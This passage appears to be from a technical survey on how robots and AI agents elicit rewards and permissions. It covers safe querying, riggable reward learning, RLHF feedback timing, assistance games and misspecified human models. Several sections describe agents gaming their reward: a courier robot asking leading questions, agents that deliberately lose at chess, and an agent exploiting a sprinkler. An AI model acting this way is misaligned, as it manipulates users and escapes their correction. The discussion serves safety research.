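The greedy method asks about A and B because the best route uses both. If the user permits only C, the robot doesn't find out, so it takes the safe route and loses 10. If it asked about A and C instead, it would lose at most 1.

Unlike the shortcuts that can underestimate a policy's regret, shortcuts in choosing these questions cannot make the robot less safe. The robot may ask a less useful question, but it still changes only what it knows it is free to change.

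### Tests on random carpets

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated 6 × 6 grid, with the robot in one corner and the switch in the opposite corner. They placed 10 carpets at random, and the robot did not know whether it was allowed to dirty any of them. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while every other square carried a random penalty between 0 and 1. The left column and top row never contained carpets, so a safe route always existed. In each of 1,500 trials, the robot could ask one question before it moved.

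The algorithm always found a minimax-regret query, and took less time than checking every question. The greedy method often did as well when k, the number of features the robot could ask about, was small, but did worse by comparison as k grew. The gap was largest when k was 4 and all 10 carpets were relevant, which allows 210 questions. Once k approached 10, all the methods that asked about unknown features did well, because there were few questions to choose from.

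Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the simulated user a fixed probability of permitting each change, and measured expected regret instead of worst-case regret. When permission was very unlikely, questions rarely helped and the choice of method mattered little. When permission was almost certain, the greedy method did as well as the slower algorithm. At probabilities in between, the slower algorithm did better.

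They scored each question on a scale from 0 for the best question to 1 for a useless one. The score measures how well a method chooses questions, but not how much time the answers save. The study also involved no real users, so it cannot show whether people would find the questions easy to answer.

### When the robot knows no safe route

The 2018 method starts from a safe route, but there may not be one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy that reaches the goal or proves that none exists. Standing still changes nothing, but it does not count because it does not reach the goal. The robot has an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change, which it uses to try to ask as few questions as possible on average.

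Suppose there are two routes to the switch, and both cross the carpet. One also requires moving a box, and the other opening a door. To prove that no safe route exists, the robot must find a locked feature on every route. It could do this by finding that the carpet is locked, or that both the box and the door are.

To prove that a safe route exists, the robot must find at least one free feature in every minimal set of features that would block all the routes if locked. Here these sets are {carpet} and {box, door}. Both tasks are set-cover problems, in which the aim is to cover a collection of sets with as few items as possible, but the robot doesn't know in advance which of the two it can complete.

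Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that favours questions likely to make progress on both tasks. For each feature, the rule multiplies the probability that the feature is free by the share of blocking sets it would then deal with. It adds this to the probability that the feature is locked multiplied by the share of routes that would then be ruled out.

If the carpet has a 50% chance of being free and the box and door each have a 60% chance, the carpet scores 0.75 and the others score 0.5. The robot asks about the carpet first and needs an average of 1.7 questions, the fewest possible. A simpler method, which starts with the feature most likely to be free on the most promising route, needs an average of 2.24.

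The rule can still make the agent ask questions in an inefficient order. If the carpet has a 90% chance of being free and the others have a 10% chance each, the agent asks about the carpet first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Under a more elaborate rule that also takes into account the estimated probability that a safe route exists, the agent starts with the box or the door and needs 2.09.

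In 200 simulated trials for each setting, with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the minimum average number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time, and the two rules took much less. The more elaborate rule did slightly better but took a little more computation. Simpler methods did well only when permission was very likely or very unlikely.

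Once the robot finds a safe route, it can use the 2018 method to look for a better one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) starts with two requirements for an agent, that it rarely asks for help and that it has low regret over a long series of decisions.

### What the cautious default costs

A cautious robot often cannot do the job when users permit few changes. In the last example, a safe route exists only 17% of the time. The robot asks roughly two questions on average and, in the other 83% of cases, then tells the user that it cannot do the job.

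A yes-or-no permission also rules out compromise. Suppose the courier's user values a flower bed at 12 minutes. The edge is the best route, with a value of 3.6, but it sometimes destroys a bed. If the user says that beds are locked, the robot takes the long way round, and the user loses 3.6 minutes compared with the edge. If the user says that they are free, the robot ignores the damage and goes across, which has a value of −2 and loses the user 5.6 minutes. Zhang and colleagues note that a designer could cap how often the robot enters an unsafe state instead of forbidding it, which could allow the edge, but someone would have to choose the cap.

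Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, make a similar criticism. A user may prefer a little dirt on a rug to a robot that takes ten times longer to push a box around it. They suggest setting a limit, called slack, on how much performance the robot may give up to reduce side effects. With a slack of 4 minutes, the courier would take the edge, because that route destroys the fewest beds of those that save at least 6 minutes. This approach suits damage that users can tolerate, and they exclude catastrophic effects. Refusing to act without permission is easier to defend when an effect could be catastrophic.

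They also suggest that the user could change the environment. Rolling up the rug would remove the problem without any trade-off, and earlier studies found that people are generally willing to make such small changes.

### What the robot must already know

The safety guarantee depends on a list that includes every feature the user cares about. If the list omits the cat, the robot cannot ask about it, and treating unknown features as locked does not protect it. Features missing from the model are also a problem for other forms of elicitation.

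In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) study a robot that does not know in advance which actions cause side effects. It groups similar states and asks more about the groups where earlier feedback has revealed mistakes. It can ask the user to approve actions, correct them or demonstrate better ones, and it considers how much effort each kind of answer requires. It applies what it learns to similar states, so feedback about one vase can help it avoid damaging another. But it initially assumes that all its actions are harmless, the opposite of the cautious default. Its description of the world must also be detailed enough to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

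Language-model agents usually have no explicit list of unknown features, so they have to recognise when they lack permission. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested this in a small controlled study with 20 cases and five model families. Accuracy was about 90% when the agent already had permission, but 65% to 80% when it did not, depending on how strictly the researchers scored its questions.

The robot also needs an accurate model of what its actions do. If the model omits the fact that a door swings into a vase, the robot could get permission to open the door and then break the vase.

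Zhang and colleagues also assume that permissions are independent. This assumption can waste questions, since a user who lets the robot move one box may feel the same about all of them. It can also be dangerous. A user may be happy for the robot to leave either an interior door or the front door open, but not both, because the cat could then get out. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more detailed permissions, such as letting the robot open a door as long as it closes the door again. In the house example, asking about the carpet then becomes more useful than asking whether d2 can stay open, since closing the door takes only one extra step. But each extra condition increases the number of policies the algorithm may have to consider.

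A permission set in advance may not fit a later context, according to a review of 21 proposed permission systems and 5 commercial agents cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Asking again before every action would avoid this problem but take more of the user's time.

Finally, the method assumes every answer is true. Regan and Boutilier make the same assumption and leave mistaken answers to future work. If the user mistakenly forbids changing a feature, the robot may take a slower route or give up, but if the user mistakenly allows the change, the robot no longer has any reason to protect that feature.

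## Asking before optimising and asking during it

The systems described so far choose their own questions but gain nothing by getting one answer rather than another. A system that is already trying to earn the reward it is asking about benefits more from some answers than from others.

Suppose the courier robot scores each trip by what the user has said about flower beds, and can predict how the user will respond to different wordings of a question. If it asks, "The flowers don't matter, do they?", the user will politely agree, and the robot can set w to 0, cross the flower bed and score 10. If it asks, "How many minutes is a flower bed worth to you?", the user will say 40, and the robot can score at most 0, by going the long way round. The robot therefore asks the leading question, and its trip across the flower bed has a true value of −30.

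*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this danger in general, for an agent that learns its reward function while optimising it. Most systems do these in separate stages. The paper's results are the strongest argument for asking before optimising.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Let h be a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes. A learning process ρ assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R once the history is complete. The agent then chooses the policy π with the highest expected score under whichever reward function it ends up with:

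V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The agent's actions affect h, and h determines both how well the agent does and which reward function judges it.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent can only discover the reward function, not change it. Formally, let μ be a possible environment, which includes how the user would respond to anything the agent does. There must be some rule η that links reward functions to environments, such that for every R and every h

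P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h),

with the sum over all environments. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

A weaker condition looks only at averages. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, for any history k so far,

Σ P(h | k, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. The courier's process is riggable, because the robot expects to end up with w = 0 if it asks the leading question and w = 40 if it asks the neutral one.

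Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child finds it easier to succeed as a banker, which scores 10, than as a doctor, which scores 1.

| What the child believes | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
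| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same with both parents, but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. The converse holds only in a limited sense. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same best policy. But the reward functions in the matching process can be strange. In the second row of the table, if both parents say banker, the matching process gives the child 1.5 times the banker's reward minus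 half the doctor's.

### How these processes go wrong

Even an unriggable process can let an agent reverse its own goal. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its reward function rewards a win by its own side. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that makes the function reward a win by the other side instead. The function is equally likely to favour White or Black whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward and then deliberately loses.

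A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept a loss that is certain under every reward function it might have. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while becoming a doctor earns only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an agent to accept such a loss, and that every riggable process would do so after some relabelling of its reward functions.

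They also trained agents on a small grid. Money worth 10 to a banker lies one square north of the start, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies one square south. The father stands one square away and the mother two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The mother's answer is correct by definition. A standard agent gives each career equal weight until it asks a parent, then takes its reward function from the first parent it asks. A "counterfactual" agent uses the answer the mother would give, whether or not it asks her.

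| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
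| They agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it anyway, because only an actual answer changes its reward function. For the same reason, it avoids asking in the second case. These are toy problems in which the agent knows in advance how likely each answer is. They show that such behaviour is optimal under a badly designed learning process, but they don't show how often it occurs in practice.

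Asking before acting does not prevent these problems, which come from judging the agent by the answer it obtains. In the first case, the agent asks before it collects anything, and in the career example, the child asks before choosing a career.

A robot that treats the answer as evidence about w behaves differently. Suppose half of users have w = 0 and half have w = 40, and all of them agree with the leading question but answer the neutral one truthfully. If the courier scores itself by the answer, the leading question is worth 10 and the neutral one 5 on average. If it treats the answer as evidence, it learns nothing from the leading question, so its best route after asking it is the edge, with an expected value of 2. The neutral question is still worth 5, so the courier asks that one.

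Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but this does not change what the other person would have written. In the courier example, the robot would use the answer that the user would have given to a standard neutral question. Someone still has to choose that question, and the robot has to estimate an answer that it may never hear.

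They also concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Avoiding this means settling a great deal in advance, which favours asking first, but then people can't correct the reward once they see its faults.

### Feedback that comes too early

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues found that the chance to ask people during optimisation can matter a lot. They used online RLHF, in which people compared clips one or two seconds long while the policy kept learning.

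"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports an experiment in which all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. On the Atari game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This is a case of distribution shift, since the early clips did not cover the situations that the trained agent reached.

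Each Atari agent in these experiments learned from 5,500 comparisons, and the results were averaged over about three runs. A program made the comparisons using the game's true reward, so human error cannot explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

In their own schedule, they asked most of the questions early but kept asking during training. They began with clips from an untrained policy, then reduced the rate of questions in inverse proportion to training time, so each doubling of training time brought roughly the same number of new questions.

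Some useful questions can be asked only after optimisation has begun. The researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Before training, the robot did nothing resembling a backflip that a judge could have assessed. Showing a judge random states would not have helped either, because in a complicated environment most states are unreachable and the desired behaviour occupies only a small part of the rest.

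In RLHF for language models, developers now usually begin with a model that already performs well and use a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to it, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper on reward repair. This makes early comparisons less likely to become irrelevant. Some workflows also collect new comparisons of the updated model's responses before each further round of training. The Pong result is therefore a stronger warning about agents that start from nothing than about capable models that change only a little.

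The Pong experiment is also not quite a fair test of elicitation as Regan and Boutilier describe it. The system optimised one fitted reward function, although the early clips may have given very little information about the reward for winning a point. A system that kept the whole feasible set of reward functions could have calculated that its maximum regret was still large, and asked about winning points before it stopped. But that calculation would have required information about which policies were possible in Pong and what would happen under each one.

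### What asking first presupposes

Regan and Boutilier's guarantee requires an accurate model of the environment. Without one, a system can ask good questions about the reward and still choose badly.

Suppose the courier has learned that w is between 5 and 30, so it takes the edge and stops asking. If a trip along the edge really destroys 0.5 beds on average instead of 0.2, that route is worth 6 − 0.5w. At w = 30 it is worth −9, while the long way round is worth 0, so the true maximum regret is 9. The courier could not discover this mistake by asking about flower beds, but it probably would after a few dozen trips.

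Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove limits on the cumulative regret of a system that learns from comparisons, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the system knows how the environment works, the limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds and depends on the number of features, but not on the number of states. If it also has to learn how the environment works, the limit includes extra terms that grow with the numbers of states and actions.

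In their experiments, they could not use the part of the method that searches all the policies that might still be best, because the true rewards were not simple weighted sums and the search becomes intractable with a neural network as the reward function. Regan and Boutilier's calculations depend on a similar search. So for large problems, a designer who wants to ask before optimising may have no practical way to tell when the system has asked enough.

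An agent can also learn about the reward by acting. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies an agent that works with a partner who knows the reward and responds to what the agent does. It shows that the agent can learn the reward efficiently if its own policies strongly affect what happens next. The courier, for example, could block the garden path and see whether the user steps on a flower bed or walks round it.

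### Assistance games

An assistance game treats learning the reward and acting on it as a single problem. Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. Only the human observes θ, but both know its prior distribution. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines a solution as the pair of strategies with the highest expected discounted reward.

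In an assistance game, θ is fixed before either player acts, so a leading question cannot change it. If the robot has a correct model of the human and updates its beliefs accordingly, its learning process is therefore uninfluenceable, even though it learns and acts at the same time.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues for a practical advantage of combining asking with optimising, which is that the assistant can reduce its uncertainty where it matters for its decisions. This lets it postpone a question until the answer would affect what it does next. Suppose the courier robot has a single delivery to make and all three routes start with the drive to the garden gate. There is a 50% chance that the garden is shut, which leaves only the long way round. A robot that asks before setting off always needs at least one question, while one that drives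 to the gate first needs none half of the time, because a shut garden leaves it no choice of route.

The robot can postpone its question here because driving to the gate does no harm and the user can still answer when it arrives. If the route crossed a flower bed, the robot would have to ask before setting off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) models a harder case, in which an agent cannot learn anything about the reward until a certain time and then learns it completely. Until then, the agent has to act so that it will be in a good position whatever the reward turns out to be.

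Assistants can learn to seek information without being told to. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained an assistant alongside a simulated partner who knew the task. The assistant learned to seek information, and in one case it inferred what its partner wanted from the partner's lack of movement. By the end of training, it was earning nearly all of their joint reward.

For a long time, assistance games were too hard to solve outside simple settings. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* applies a planning algorithm to building tasks in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. People who worked with the resulting assistant needed significantly fewer actions to finish. The assistant could learn from what its partner did as they built, whereas listing every possible reward function before starting would be hopeless with so many goals.

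The guarantees for assistance games also differ from those for minimax regret. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. They measure "assistance regret", a form of cumulative regret that compares the pair with the best joint policies in hindsight. Low cumulative regret still allows some bad early decisions, which may be acceptable for a courier that makes thousands of trips, but not if the first mistake could be disastrous.

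The main weakness is the model of the human. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that rewards can be hard to infer if the model describes human behaviour badly, and that even slightly wrong reward functions can have catastrophic results. If the courier assumed that people answer leading questions truthfully, it would have no particular reason to ask one, but it would believe the answer if it did.

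### Repairing a reward after optimisation

Optimising a reward is also a way to find out what is wrong with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this in a method called preference-based reward repair. It starts from a hand-written reward function and an existing reference policy, then repeats three steps:

1. It trains a policy on the current reward function.
2. It collects comparisons between trajectories from the new policy and trajectories from the reference policy.
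3. It fits a correction, which it adds to the hand-written reward.

The correction is a neural network trained to change the hand-written reward as little as possible. If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, training discourages any change to the rewards along either one. If the ranking is wrong, training favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising the reward of the better one. The researchers chose this because hand-written rewards usually fail by scoring some bad behaviour too highly. They relax both restrictions as comparisons accumulate, in case the hand-written reward has other faults.

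Suppose the courier robot's designer forgot about the flowers and the reference policy is the long way round. The robot first learns to go across. A user whose w is 40 prefers the long way round, so the correction has to count each bed as worth at least 10 minutes. If it sets the value just above 10, the robot switches to the edge. The user still prefers the long way round, which raises the value above 30, and the robot then goes the long way round. Two comparisons have corrected the reward, each involving a route the robot was about to take.

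The same procedure can miss a better route. If w is 7, going across is worth 3, so the user prefers it to the long way round and the procedure leaves the reward unchanged, even though the edge is worth 4.6. If w is just under 10, the robot loses almost 4 minutes by not taking the edge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons and no errors in the answers, the repaired policy eventually does at least as well as the reference policy. This is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on regret. A designer could combine the two approaches by calculating the courier's maximum regret after the first answer, which is 4, and then asking whether a bed is worth at least 5 minutes.

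They tested the method on simulated pandemic, insulin and highway tasks like those in their 2026 study, and on a fourth task, watering tomatoes in a small grid. In the tomato task, an agent could earn the hand-written reward by standing at a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered. Each round used 361 comparisons for the tomato and highway tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. They averaged the results over three runs.

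After two rounds of repair, the method beat every alternative on three of the four tasks and, on the traffic task, matched a version of RLHF that learned the reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative on all four tasks, and its policies also did better than the reference policies. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well, which suggests that the reference policy's main role is to provide examples of behaviour that the optimised policy would not.

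The failures of the other methods show that asking during optimisation is not enough. After 1,800 comparisons on the tomato task, RLHF had learned to reward every visit to a tomato instead of only the first, so the agent stayed on one plant. Another method also corrected the hand-written reward, but compared only trajectories from its own latest policy. Its agent kept heading for the sprinkler, and the comparisons provided no information about the tomatoes at the other end of the grid.

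The evidence has two large gaps. The answers came from the true reward functions, with some random error, rather than from people, and probably no one would compare 6,241 pairs of complete pandemics. All the bad policies also ran in simulators, but a hospital could not find the faults in an insulin reward by trying the optimised policy on patients. The repair also did not last on the insulin task, where performance eventually fell when the researchers trained a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair.

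### Who controls the questions

The dispute is more about whether a system can earn a higher score by changing what it learns than about when it asks. Armstrong and colleagues' agents can rig the result in this way even when they ask first. A robot that solves an assistance game with a correct model of its user asks as it goes, but cannot rig the result.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separate asking from optimising within each round of their loop. The policy learns to maximise the current reward function on one set of trajectories, and judges compare a different set, so the policy earns nothing extra in that round by influencing their answers. Christiano and colleagues also keep the choice of clips separate from the policy, by selecting pairs on which their reward models' predictions differ. The separation is imperfect because the clips still show the policy's own behaviour, and repeated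 training could favour behaviour that merely looks good to the judges.

A system that asks first can still have a bad incentive. Suppose the courier chooses questions only to lower its calculated regret. If it asks whether a bed is worth at least 5 minutes and the user says yes, its calculated regret is still 2, but this falls to 0 if it asks the leading question and accepts the answer. A system free to word its own questions might choose the leading one, even before it starts to optimise the reward. Regan and Boutilier's bound queries limit this, because the system chooses only which reward to ask about and what number to use.

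Timing still matters because a system should ask before it does anything it cannot undo, and it can only ask about problems that it or its designer can foresee. Both are reasons to ask some questions at the start and more when the system learns something that changes the calculation.

The courier robot could do this with a fixed set of neutral questions. It asks about 5 and 30 minutes, learns that w lies between them, and takes the edge. After some trips, it finds that this route destroys 0.5 beds on average, which raises the edge's maximum regret to 9 minutes. The robot switches to the long way round, which has the smallest maximum regret, at 5 minutes, and asks whether a bed is worth at least 12 minutes. If the user says yes, the long way round is certainly the best route. If not, the robot returns to the edge, where its maximum regret is now 1.5 minutes. The robot destroys some flower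 beds before it discovers the mistake, so this procedure is less suitable where mistakes can do serious harm, such as in a hospital.

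## When the user's answers are misread

A limit on regret covers only the reward functions in the feasible set. If the true reward lies outside the set, the robot can calculate a maximum regret of 0 and still choose a bad route. The true reward can end up outside the set because the user gives a wrong answer or because the robot's reward function leaves something out. In both cases below, the courier's user values a flower bed at 10 minutes.

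In the first case, the robot asks whether a bed is worth at least 5 minutes, and the user mistakenly says no. In the second, the user correctly answers that a bed is worth at least 5 minutes but less than 30. However, the route along the edge also wakes a neighbour, which is as bad for the user as losing 8 minutes, and the robot's reward function doesn't include this.

| Case | Range of w | Route | Calculated maximum regret | True value of route | True value of best route | True loss |
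|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0 to 5 | Across | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Missing cost | 5 to 30 | Edge | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

The robot has no reason to ask another question in either case, because its calculated regret is already 0. In the second case, learning w more precisely would not help, because no w gives all three routes their true values.

### Allowing for mistakes

One remedy is to leave a margin around each answer, as Regan and Boutilier do when a user is unsure. With a margin of m minutes, a no to "at least 5" rules out only values above 5 + m, and going across has a maximum regret of 0.8m. A margin of 2 minutes gives a maximum regret of 1.6 but still excludes the true value of 10. A margin of 5 minutes includes the true value, but the best single route then has a maximum regret of 4, the same as before the robot asked, so the answer is useless on its own.

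Another remedy is to treat answers as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose every w between 0 and 40 is equally likely, and the user answers any question wrongly 10% of the time. After a no to "at least 5", the probability that w is below 5 is only 56%, because seven users in eight have a higher w and a tenth of those say no by mistake. The edge now has the highest expected value, at 3.75 minutes, so the robot takes it and the user with w = 10 loses nothing. If the user says no three times and the mistakes are independent, the probability that w is below 5 rises to 99%.

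Misread answers weaken the guarantee on regret. If any answer might be wrong, no value of w can be ruled out, so maximum regret over all possible values never falls. The robot can only limit regret over a range that probably contains the true w, and that probability depends on the assumed error rate. It also depends on whether errors are independent, since a user who has misunderstood a question will probably give the same wrong answer if asked three times.

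Consistent errors are even harder to handle. A user with w = 10 who always answers as if w were 4 gives the same answers as a truthful user with w = 4, so no number of bound queries can distinguish them.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers a milder kind of bias. There are two possible reward functions, and the answers help to distinguish them in only a fraction α of situations. In those situations, a judge prefers the better action with probability ½ + ε if the first reward function is true and ½ − ε if the second is. Elsewhere, the answers are coin tosses. If choosing the wrong reward function costs γ, then after n situations the expected loss under at least one of the two is no less than

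(γ / 4) · exp(−n · α · κ),

where κ is about 8ε² when ε is small. Gaikwad also proves that a system that knows where the bias lies can reduce the loss to η using an average of at most log(γ/η) / (2αε²) situations.

With α at 1% and ε at 0.1, cutting the loss to a hundredth of γ takes at least about 4,000 situations by the first result and at most about 23,000 by the second. Both figures grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), and the proof of the lower limit holds even if the system knows where the bias lies. The working paper therefore proves that rare, weak evidence takes a long time to collect. It does not prove that knowing where the bias lies shortens that time, although Gaikwad presents this knowledge as the solution. The section on experiments describes protocols but reports no results.

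### Models of human behaviour

An assumed error rate is a simple model of how people behave. More elaborate models can be wrong too, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much that matters. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a person's reward function from what the person does. It usually assumes one of three models:

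- The person always acts optimally.
- The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally. A higher β means fewer mistakes.
- The person maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably (maximal causal entropy).

Let f be the system's assumed model of how the person behaves, and g the way the person really behaves. A person with reward function R* follows the policy g(R*), and the system looks for a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R*). Leaving aside some technical conditions, Skalse and Abate call f "ε-robust" to g if every such R is within distance ε of R*.

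To measure the distance between two reward functions, they remove differences that cannot affect how a reward function ranks policies, scale both functions to length 1, and halve the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way. At 0.5 the functions point 60 degrees apart, and at 1 they point in opposite directions.

A tiny error in the discount factor can produce a large distance between the learned and true reward functions. Suppose a person discounts by 0.94 per step, but the system assumes 0.95. The system could learn a reward function with a spurious term that gives 950 for entering some state, −50 for each further step there, and −1,000 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.95, these amounts always cancel out, so the term doesn't change the behaviour the system expects, and watching the person provides no evidence against it. At 0.94, entering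 the state and staying there for ever is worth an extra 167. Larger amounts would increase this error, however close the two discount factors were.

An error about how the environment works has a similar effect. In the courier example, the reward could be raised by 40 when a trip along the edge destroys a bed and lowered by 10 when it does not. If one trip in five destroys a bed, this change leaves the average reward the same. If the true figure is three in ten, it adds 5 minutes to the route's value.

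Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor or the environment, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Their earlier article, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), used a cruder test that classed two reward functions as either equivalent or not. By that test, the Boltzmann-rational model was robust to at least moderate errors of other kinds, while the optimal model was highly sensitive to them.

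The 2024 paper also shows that small errors in the observed behaviour can be enough to make the inferred reward wrong. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational one, no bound below 1 is guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Suppose two Boltzmann-rational users with β = 1 choose between going across and the long way round. One has w = 9.99 and goes across 50.25% of the time, while the other has w = 10.01 and does so 49.75% of the time. They behave almost identically but rank the two routes in opposite orders.

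But mistaking one of these users for the other would waste only a hundredth of a minute. The measure of distance ignores the size of rewards, so a trivial mistake can count as a complete failure. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that weaker guarantees may be possible with other measures.

They also report that a wrong value for β does no harm, because it only scales the learned rewards and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ranking is enough for choosing a policy, but not for deciding when to stop asking, because if the learned rewards are half their true size, the calculated regret is also half its true size.

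These results assume unlimited observations, so collecting more would not help. The system also cannot simply learn how the person behaves from the same observations. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify both a reward function and a model of behaviour from one set of data. They suggest limiting the reward functions that the system considers. For example, the courier's reward function has only one unknown weight, so the system cannot infer a spurious bonus of 950. But the limits must not exclude the true reward function, as they do when the robot's reward function omits the neighbour.

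### What people compare

Asking people directly does not avoid these assumptions. The usual model in RLHF, Bradley-Terry, assumes that people tend to prefer the clip that contains more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead prefer the clip that shows better decisions. They call the usual assumption the partial return model. Their alternative, the regret preference model, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each clip's total reward with minus its regret:

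P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B))).

The regret of a clip is

regret(A) = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the steps in the clip, V*(s) is the best value achievable from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. A clip in which every action is optimal has a regret of 0.

Suppose the courier's user has w = 10 and watches two clips that stop halfway. In the first, the robot is crossing the garden and has saved 5 minutes without yet reaching a flower bed. In the second, it is going along the edge and has saved 3 minutes. Under the partial return model, the user has an 88% chance of preferring the first clip. Under the regret model, the chance is 2%, because crossing the garden is a mistake worth 4 minutes.

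If the user prefers the second clip, a system that assumes preferences reflect partial return will misread the answer. Neither clip shows damaged flower beds, so the system cannot attribute the preference to them and may infer that driving through the garden is bad in itself.

The two models agree when both clips start in the same place, continue to the end of the task and involve no chance events. They differ most when a clip stops before the consequences appear.

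Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers generated by the regret model are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, but answers generated by the partial return model may not be. In a task with a reward of -1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it best never to reach the goal. Comparing two clips of the same length cannot reveal this change, because it raises their total rewards equally.

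Perfectly consistent answers can also contain too little information to identify the best choice. Suppose an agent can choose between nothing and a gamble with equal chances of winning x and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if x is above 10, but a user who compares only the results will rank winning above nothing and nothing above losing, whether x is 9 or 11. Random mistakes would help, because under the Bradley-Terry model their frequency shows how strong a preference is.

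The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely when they know little about the task. It is also harder to use, because the system has to estimate the best achievable values for each reward function it considers during training.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on comparisons they collected from people online. The regret model predicted the answers better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies.

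### Changing how people answer

Developers could help people answer as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a simple delivery game. They taught participants the game's rewards, such as −1 for most moves and 50 for reaching the destination, then asked them to compare short paths.

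Some participants saw each path's partial return or regret on screen. Others learned to calculate one of these figures, then compared paths in the same game or in a new one with different rewards. A further group answered a reworded question, either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The control groups answered a general question, such as "Which path do you prefer?" The last two columns give the share of answers that each model predicted correctly, ignoring random error.

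| Change | Target model | People (changed group, control group) | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
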